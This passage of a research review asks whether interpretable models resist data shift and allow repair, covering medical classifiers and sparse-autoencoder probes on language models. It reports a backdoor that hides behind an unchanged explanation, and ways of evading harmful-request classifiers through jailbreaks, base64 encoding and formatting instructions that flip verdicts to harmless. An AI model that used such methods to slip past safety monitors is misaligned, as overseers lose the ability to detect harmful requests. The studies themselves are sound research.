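All three models are bottlenecks with the same concepts, so interpretability cannot explain the extra 4 points. They seem to come from the pathologist's knowledge, although the uncertainty is large (the last figure has a margin of 5.6 points either way). Pang and colleagues found smaller gains of the same kind on skin images.

The gain did not replicate well. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared bottlenecks trained with and without clinical priorities on the same blood and skin images, using two image networks. In six comparisons on shifted data, the priorities raised the F1 score once, left it unchanged once and lowered it four times, in the worst case from 27.1 to 10.2. The paper discusses KnoBo but does not rerun it.

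They mainly studied why bottlenecks fail on new equipment. In the training images, the material around a cell's nucleus looks mostly blue, but the stain used by one of the new sources turns it pink. The concept predictor is a black box, and its outputs for colour then become misleading. Readable concepts don't prevent the failure, because the final layer is applying sensible weights to bad inputs. One bottleneck fell from 99.8 per cent accuracy on familiar cells to 37.4 per cent on cells with the new stain. A second, which differed only in its image network, fell to 75.1 per cent.

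The concepts did make it possible to repair the model with only four labelled images of each cell type. Software identified the concepts whose scores had become unstable, switched some off and doubled others. This raised accuracy from 37.4 to 55.0 per cent without reducing accuracy on the original images. Retraining on the same images raised it to 75.7 per cent, but accuracy on the original images fell to 63.0 per cent. Neither research group tested an ordinary network, so it is unclear whether one would have performed better or worse with the new stain.

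### Deliberate manipulation

A model can also fail because somebody tampers with it, which is a different problem from a new scanner or stain.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked *prototype networks*, which classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored patches from the training images. They replaced the stored patches in a network that recognises bird species with patches from photographs of cars. After they adjusted the network slightly, it was 83.6 per cent accurate, down from 86.1. It identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly by the similarity between the bird's eye and a headlight. Like the bottlenecks that kept working with Roman-law terms for concepts, the network could predict accurately without a sensible explanation.

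In a second attack, Baniecki and Biecek planted a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes the prediction. They retrained a skin cancer network so that a small pattern in a corner of the image reversed its diagnosis. The trigger worked about 85 per cent of the time, and accuracy on normal images fell by at most about 5 points. They could also train the network to display nearly the same explanation with or without the trigger, so a doctor who checked the explanation would see nothing wrong.

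Both attacks require full access to the model, and the second also requires control over its training. They are a good reason not to trust an interpretable network from an unknown supplier, but they don't show how such a network would perform at a new hospital. Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottlenecks are harder to fool in these ways because training ties each concept to labels that a person can check against the image.

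The developers of the skin cancer network had reported that it could recognise images unlike its training data and decline to classify them. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce this. When they showed photographs of birds to networks for skin lesions and bone X-rays, the networks classed about 65 per cent of the photographs as familiar and gave a diagnosis for every one.

### Classifiers for language models

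Sparse autoencoders provide a different test of whether readable inputs help. Engineers can train a linear classifier to detect something about a text that a language model is processing, such as whether a request is harmful. The classifier's inputs can be the model's raw internal activity or the labelled features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from it. The classifier trained on raw activity is the black box in this comparison because, although its form is simple, its inputs are thousands of numbers that people can't interpret. One might expect the classifier trained on labelled features to be more robust, since a feature for "dangerous pathogens" should mean the same thing in any wording or language.

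In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported some support for this in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained both kinds of classifier to recognise requests related to biological weapons. They then translated the requests into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. On these altered requests, the classifier that used features had an AUC of 0.96 and the one that used raw activity had 0.90, a larger gap than on the unaltered requests.

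The researchers asked readers to treat this as a preliminary result from a lab meeting. On another set of requests, labelled "human", the classifier using raw activity did slightly better. Both classifiers, including the one using readable features, also learned a spurious pattern. In the training data, instructions about academic formatting were associated with harmless requests. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful requests, both classifiers rated almost all of them harmless.

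Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much larger comparison on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, and for eight of them they built or borrowed a shifted test set:

- three tasks in which the test sentences were in another language
- three tasks about historical figures, with altered names or cartoon characters in the test
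- two tasks, on grammar and on logical relations between sentences, with deliberately extreme test examples

On these shifted sets, plain logistic regression on the raw activity generally outperformed the classifiers that used features.

One feature, which software had described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors", detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. It had learned mostly an English phrase rather than the concept in its description. Another feature, supposedly for laboratory equipment, did slightly better on the French sentences, with an AUC of 0.65, and nobody knows why.

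This contrasts with the features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which responded to the same concept in several languages. The two results are compatible, because some features can be multilingual and others not, and the language models and autoencoders differed. But someone who reads only a feature's description can't tell which kind it is. (Removing features that looked irrelevant recovered only a small part of the loss.)

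Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain why their results differed from Anthropic's. The Anthropic study, by Bricken and colleagues, covered a single topic and used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. It did the same with the raw activity, for which this method works poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their comparison on 60 ordinary tasks without a shift. When they used the highest values only for the features, the features beat the raw activity 19.6 per cent of the time. When they also used a better method to combine the raw activity across words, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. Part of the advantage Anthropic found for features may therefore have come from comparing them with a weak method.

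Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a more practical task in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, some of them disguised with *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The shifted test used new jailbreaks. They had expected a classifier with a few readable features to pick up fewer spurious patterns, but it did worse than a plain linear classifier, which was nearly perfect. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. By December, Nanda (2025) was arguing in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers should judge interpretability methods by measurable results on concrete tasks.

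Current autoencoders may be the problem. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions captured about 71 per cent of the variation. The test did not involve data shift, but a classifier can hardly rely on a stable concept that its autoencoder never found. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers who ran the 113-task comparison, leaves open whether a future autoencoder will do better.

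### Knowledge or interpretability?

The KnoBo experiments come closest to separating the effects of medical knowledge and the bottleneck, because Yang and colleagues compared KnoBo with methods that had only one of the two. All the networks had first been trained on the same collection of scans. The table shows average accuracy after the reversal.

| Method | Learned concept labels? | Bottleneck? | X-rays | Skin lesions |
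|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network | No | No | 17.0% | 47.6% |
| Linear classifier on a frozen network | No | No | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| LaBo | No | Yes | 34.8% | 51.4% |
| Language-shaped learning | Yes | No | 55.1% | 59.1% |
| KnoBo | Yes | Yes | 58.8% | 70.5% |

Freezing the network accounts for almost 14 of the 41.8 points that KnoBo gained on X-rays, because a frozen network has less chance to adapt to the confounder. LaBo, a bottleneck whose concepts come from a language model and from the confounded training images, added little on X-rays and nothing on skin lesions. Language-shaped learning, which uses the same concept labels as KnoBo to train a black box, was nearly as accurate as KnoBo on X-rays but fell 11 points short on skin lesions.

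The bottleneck therefore seems to help on skin lesions. KnoBo's expected signs are unlikely to explain the difference, because removing them barely changed its overall score there (the average of the tests with and without a confounder). The number of inputs doesn't explain it either, because KnoBo also did better than linear classifiers that had the same number of unnamed features from the image network. It probably helps that the final layer can use only medically relevant answers. PCBM-h, a hybrid that uses KnoBo's concepts but adds a black box to correct the predictions, was only 30.6 per cent accurate on X-rays after the reversal. The black box apparently let the confounder affect the predictions again, although PCBM-h also scores the concepts by a cruder method.

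The articles mattered less than the paper's title suggests. When GPT-4 wrote the questions from memory, accuracy averaged over the tests before and after the reversal was 72.9 per cent on X-rays, compared with 74.3 with the articles. On skin lesions, the articles made almost no difference. The trained concept predictors mattered more. When Yang and colleagues replaced them with a simple measure of how well each image matched the words of a question, KnoBo's overall score fell from 73.7 to 69.9 on X-rays. On skin lesions it fell from 78.2 to 73.4, below the plain linear classifier's 77.4.

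Some of the concept labels are also nearly diagnoses. One question is "Is there lung collapse?", and in three of the five X-ray tests the model must distinguish atelectasis (a collapsed lung) from fluid around the lung. The predictor for that question learned from a separate collection of reports, in which a patient's sex or position did not reveal the answer. Part of KnoBo's robustness probably comes from this extra training data, which would help any model that could use it.

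Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, produce readable features without any expert saying which ones matter, and they brought no consistent gain. Anthropic's test did favour them, but the researchers had trained the autoencoder on extra biology text. On this evidence, the gains come mainly from knowledge and additional data, and a bottleneck helps by keeping the model from ignoring them. A hospital could get most of the protection on X-rays by training a black box with the same concept labels. But on X-rays without an added confounder, the black box that Yang and colleagues trained this way was 67.0 per cent accurate, compared with 73.1 per cent for KnoBo.

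## Whether people can find and fix a model's faults before the data change

In most of the tests so far, nobody corrected the models before the data changed. With a readable model, a person can notice a feature that will stop working and change the model before it fails. A developer could have repaired the earlier two-signal model this way, by removing the spurious signal. Whether this protection works depends on the reader as well as the model.

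### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case began in the mid-1990s, when a large medical project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02.

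The project also tried a method that learned readable rules. According to Caruana and colleagues, one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the records because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

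If a hospital acted on the rule, asthmatic patients would lose the care that made it true. Suppose 5 per cent of them die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die without it. The model learns from patients who received that care, so it predicts a 5 per cent risk. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8 per cent, deaths among asthmatic patients rise from 5 to 20 in every 100, a concept shift caused by using the model.

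The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they had no way to know what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received prompt care, and the networks would recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

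In 2015, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the data sets and fitted a GA2M to it. They split the patients as the original study had, with 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| GA2M | 0.858 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The old neural network's lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it near 0.86, about the same as the GA2M. In the 1990s the researchers gave up accuracy to get a model they could check, but twenty years later they could have used a GA2M and avoided that loss.

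The GA2M had 56 terms, and its plot for asthma showed the familiar drop in risk. Caruana and colleagues say an editor can repair this by setting the term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Setting a term to zero does not shift the model's predictions overall, because the training procedure makes every term's average contribution zero.

Other plots also looked suspicious. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps also because such patients receive faster care. The plot for heart rate had an odd shape because staff had entered 0 for anyone in the normal range, which left no readings between 40 and 120 in the records. A hospital that entered real readings would give the model values that were not in its training data.

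The old rules had not revealed the problem with chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the rule-based method never learned a rule about chest pain, although the neural network probably had learned the pattern. Reading a simple model can therefore make a more complex one trained on the same data seem safer than it is.

Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict who will die under normal care. The model needs repair only if it will be used to guide treatment.

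Caruana and colleagues did not report the edited model's accuracy, and they could not have tested the repair fairly on the old records. If an editor correctly raised the predicted risk for untreated asthmatic patients to 20 per cent, the model would look wrong on records in which 5 per cent of asthmatic patients died after treatment. A fair test would need data on asthmatic patients whom doctors had sent home, which would be unethical to collect. The case shows convincingly that a readable model can expose a dangerous pattern, but it does not show how much the repair helped.

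### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measured accuracy after a repair. Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders to find readable features inside a language model. They trained a classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of occupation. To create a correlation shift, they used test data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

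SHIFT has four steps:

1. Software estimates how much the classifier's error on the training biographies would change if each feature were zero, and keeps the features with large effects. Here it kept 67.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each feature and the words it makes the language model more likely to produce, then judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
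3. The software sets the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If needed, the developers train the classifier again on the same biased biographies, without those features.

The table shows results on the balanced test data. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. The last column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which would ideally be 50 per cent of the time.

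| Classifier | Occupation | Worst group | Match with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| After removing features and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

The repaired classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although its training data included no biographies of male nurses or female professors. The human judgements were also good. When software used the balanced data to pick the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender, overall accuracy was again 88.5 per cent, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9 per cent. Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with single neurons but gave up because almost none had a meaning that a person could judge.

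In the earlier tests, classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features had no consistent advantage when the data changed. The features helped in this case because people discarded most of them.

The experiment is weaker as a test of whether people can *find* a fault, because the researchers made the judgements themselves and had planted the gender pattern. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too simple. It reports that, with a different language model, deleting gender-related words from the biased biographies gave 92.7 per cent accuracy on the unbiased data, compared with 89 per cent for a classifier trained on unbiased data. A developer who already suspects gender may therefore not need the features. Their advantage would be in revealing a pattern that nobody suspected, since a developer can't delete words without knowing which ones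 matter.

Later work has not tested that advantage. *SAEBench* (2025) turns SHIFT into an automatic benchmark of how cleanly an autoencoder separates concepts, using software to pick the features most closely linked to the known spurious label. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the occupation task with three language models, and its researchers searched the features for gender.

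In *FIND* (2020), crowd workers saw word clouds for each of 30 features in a text classifier and chose the class each feature suited. If most workers disagreed with the classifier's use of a feature, the software disabled that feature. On biographies, the workers kept many features that seemed relevant to an occupation but might still have carried gender bias. On two data sets of abusive comments, disabling features made the gender bias worse. The word clouds the workers judged may have described that classifier's features inaccurately.

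### Overpriced apartments

People sometimes miss a model's fault even when they can see the whole model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a linear model with all its weights, and others saw only which features it used. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers adjusted the two versions to give the same predictions for nearly every apartment. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore came from how the model was presented.

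The last apartments in each session were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted $1.5 million, about $700,000 more than for the same apartment with one bathroom. The researchers had expected people who could see the model's weights to notice the mistake more often. In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average, very close to the model's prediction. People with a black box gave estimates further from the prediction.

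| Experiment | People | Design | Correcting the mistake with a clear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | People guess the model's prediction, see it, then give their own | Worse than with a black box (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices cut to a tenth | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People give their own estimate before they see the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing; half the people see a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning (p < 0.001), no significant difference with it |

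Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. People may have paid less attention to the apartment because the weights were too much to take in. In the first two experiments, they may also have stuck too closely to their guess of the model's prediction. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed it very well, so they started from a figure that was too high. Those with a black box guessed lower because they wrongly assumed the model would account for the strange layout. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and the difference remained, so guessing cannot be the whole explanation.

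The participants were lay people correcting single prices. An auditor might well ask why a third bathroom in a tiny apartment should be worth $350,000. But many hospitals would rely on busy staff to catch bad predictions one at a time, much as these participants did, and showing the weights made participants worse at that task. The warning removed this harm, and software can attach the same warning to a black box.

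### Equally accurate models with different plots

An analyst with plenty of time can still be misled. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of GAM on ten data sets. On data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, three of them had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, a difference well within the variation between runs. Yet race strongly affected the predicted risk of reoffending in a GAM made of smooth splines, and had almost no effect in a variant of the EBM that always works on the most useful feature next. In the spline model, predicted risk also rose steeply with the length of a person's stay, which had no effect in a third model.

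All these plots describe their own models correctly, but they differ because models can divide an effect among correlated features in different ways. If race is correlated with the number of past offences, a model can put part of the effect of race into the curve for offences and leave the curve for race flat. A reviewer who saw only the flat curve would conclude that the data contained no racial bias. An ordinary EBM spreads the effect across correlated features, so its curve for race is more likely to show some effect.

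Overlap between features also makes a model harder to repair. Deleting the asthma feature and retraining the pneumonia model might move asthma's effect into the terms for wheezing or lung disease. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining changes the remaining plots. Setting the asthma term to zero after training avoids this, but the other terms keep any of the effect they had already absorbed.

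Removing a suspicious feature does not always improve a model. When Chang and colleagues removed sex from an EBM that predicted income, its loss rose by 5.8 per cent for women and 1.5 per cent for men. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) reports a similar effect in models with more adjustable weights than they need. These models use a spurious feature to fit the training data more simply. Without it, training settles on different weights for the other features, which can reduce overall accuracy and harm some groups more than others.

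Some of the plots did expose errors in the data. An EBM trained on intensive care records showed a sudden drop in the risk of death where a measure of lung function equalled 332. Doctors often skip this test for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. A hospital that tested everyone would break this pattern, because 332 would no longer indicate a healthier patient. The EBM also showed dips in risk at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. Doctors probably start stronger treatment at these levels, so acting on the dips could repeat the asthma mistake.

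The spline model smoothed over all of this. Smooth curves may help a model handle gaps in its data, as they perhaps did for CoGA2M, but they can also hide a fixable fault. Jagged curves can show jumps that aren't real. When Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve for blood pressure, the EBM still showed a jump near 225. Someone editing a model therefore needs other evidence that a jump is real, such as a medical explanation or a second kind of model that also shows it.

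### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

To fix a model's faults before the data change, people need to predict what it will do with new data. Anyone can check an invented case, either by working through a rule list by hand or by running a black-box model. Knowing which cases to check is the hard part, and looking inside the model might help with that.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The networks learned to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also have an earlier partner. The training data contained no strings like ")(", which is valid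 under the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

All 270 networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings like ")(", some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few followed neither and classified strings by their first bracket, a shortcut they did not use on familiar data.

The researchers then examined *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that control how much it draws on each earlier symbol. They looked for heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other places. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Among 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, a comparable pattern also predicted how they would handle unfamiliar sentences.

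The same heads were a poor guide to repair. Li and colleagues forced every head to draw equally on all earlier symbols, which erased the patterns. Networks with one type of bracket-tracking head then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but networks with the other type followed it more often. In that second group, the head was a sign of the nesting rule but reduced how often the networks followed it, so an engineer who strengthened the head to protect the rule would have weakened the rule.

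A quarter of the heads of the second type also switched to attending to the opposite places when the strings were new. Erasing the patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A developer who tested an edit on familiar data would therefore have learned little about its effect after the data changed.

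Li and colleagues' forecast also relied on knowing both candidate rules in advance and having hundreds of networks to compare. These conditions are rare outside a laboratory. A hospital, for example, usually has one model and no list of the rules it might have learned.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, explain why familiar data can fail to settle what part of a model represents. If a translation program's training data contain only male doctors and no other men, a neuron that responds to these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and no training example can show which. They also cite a feature linked to a chatbot's refusals, which researchers had identified in chat data but which failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For the neuron, that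 would mean predicting how it responds to a female doctor and then testing the prediction.

### What a fair test of repair would need

In a fair test, the people repairing the model would not know its fault in advance, and the result of the repair would be measured. The doctors and engineers in the pneumonia project did not expect the asthma rule, but nobody measured the result of their repair. Marks and colleagues did, but they knew what to look for. A fair test would also include some models with no serious fault, to show how often people damage a good model.

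The shift should be natural, such as a later year or another hospital, because a planted fault may be easier to spot than a real one. Shifts from several sources should be tested, because people may be able to foresee some from the model but not others. When kidney injuries became rarer in American veterans' hospitals, no one could have foreseen it by reading the models trained on 2003 patients. In Boston, however, someone who saw that a model relied on the heart-rate code "item 211" could have asked what would happen if the software changed.

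A second team should get a black box, with the same data, time and access to doctors, and be free to use any tool, including plots of each feature's average effect and tests that change one fact about a patient. With only 46 features, such a team might have found the asthma problem by adding asthma to a patient's record and seeing the predicted risk fall. If it did as well as the team with a GA2M, the benefit would come from careful checking and would not require an interpretable model.

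Each side would need many teams, because some people are much better at finding and fixing faults than others. If the improvement in AUC after the shift typically varied by 0.02 between teams, each side would need about 16 teams to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.02. Unedited models and models with random edits would provide a baseline. The researchers would have to lock every edit before anyone saw the new data, then report accuracy on both old and new patients.
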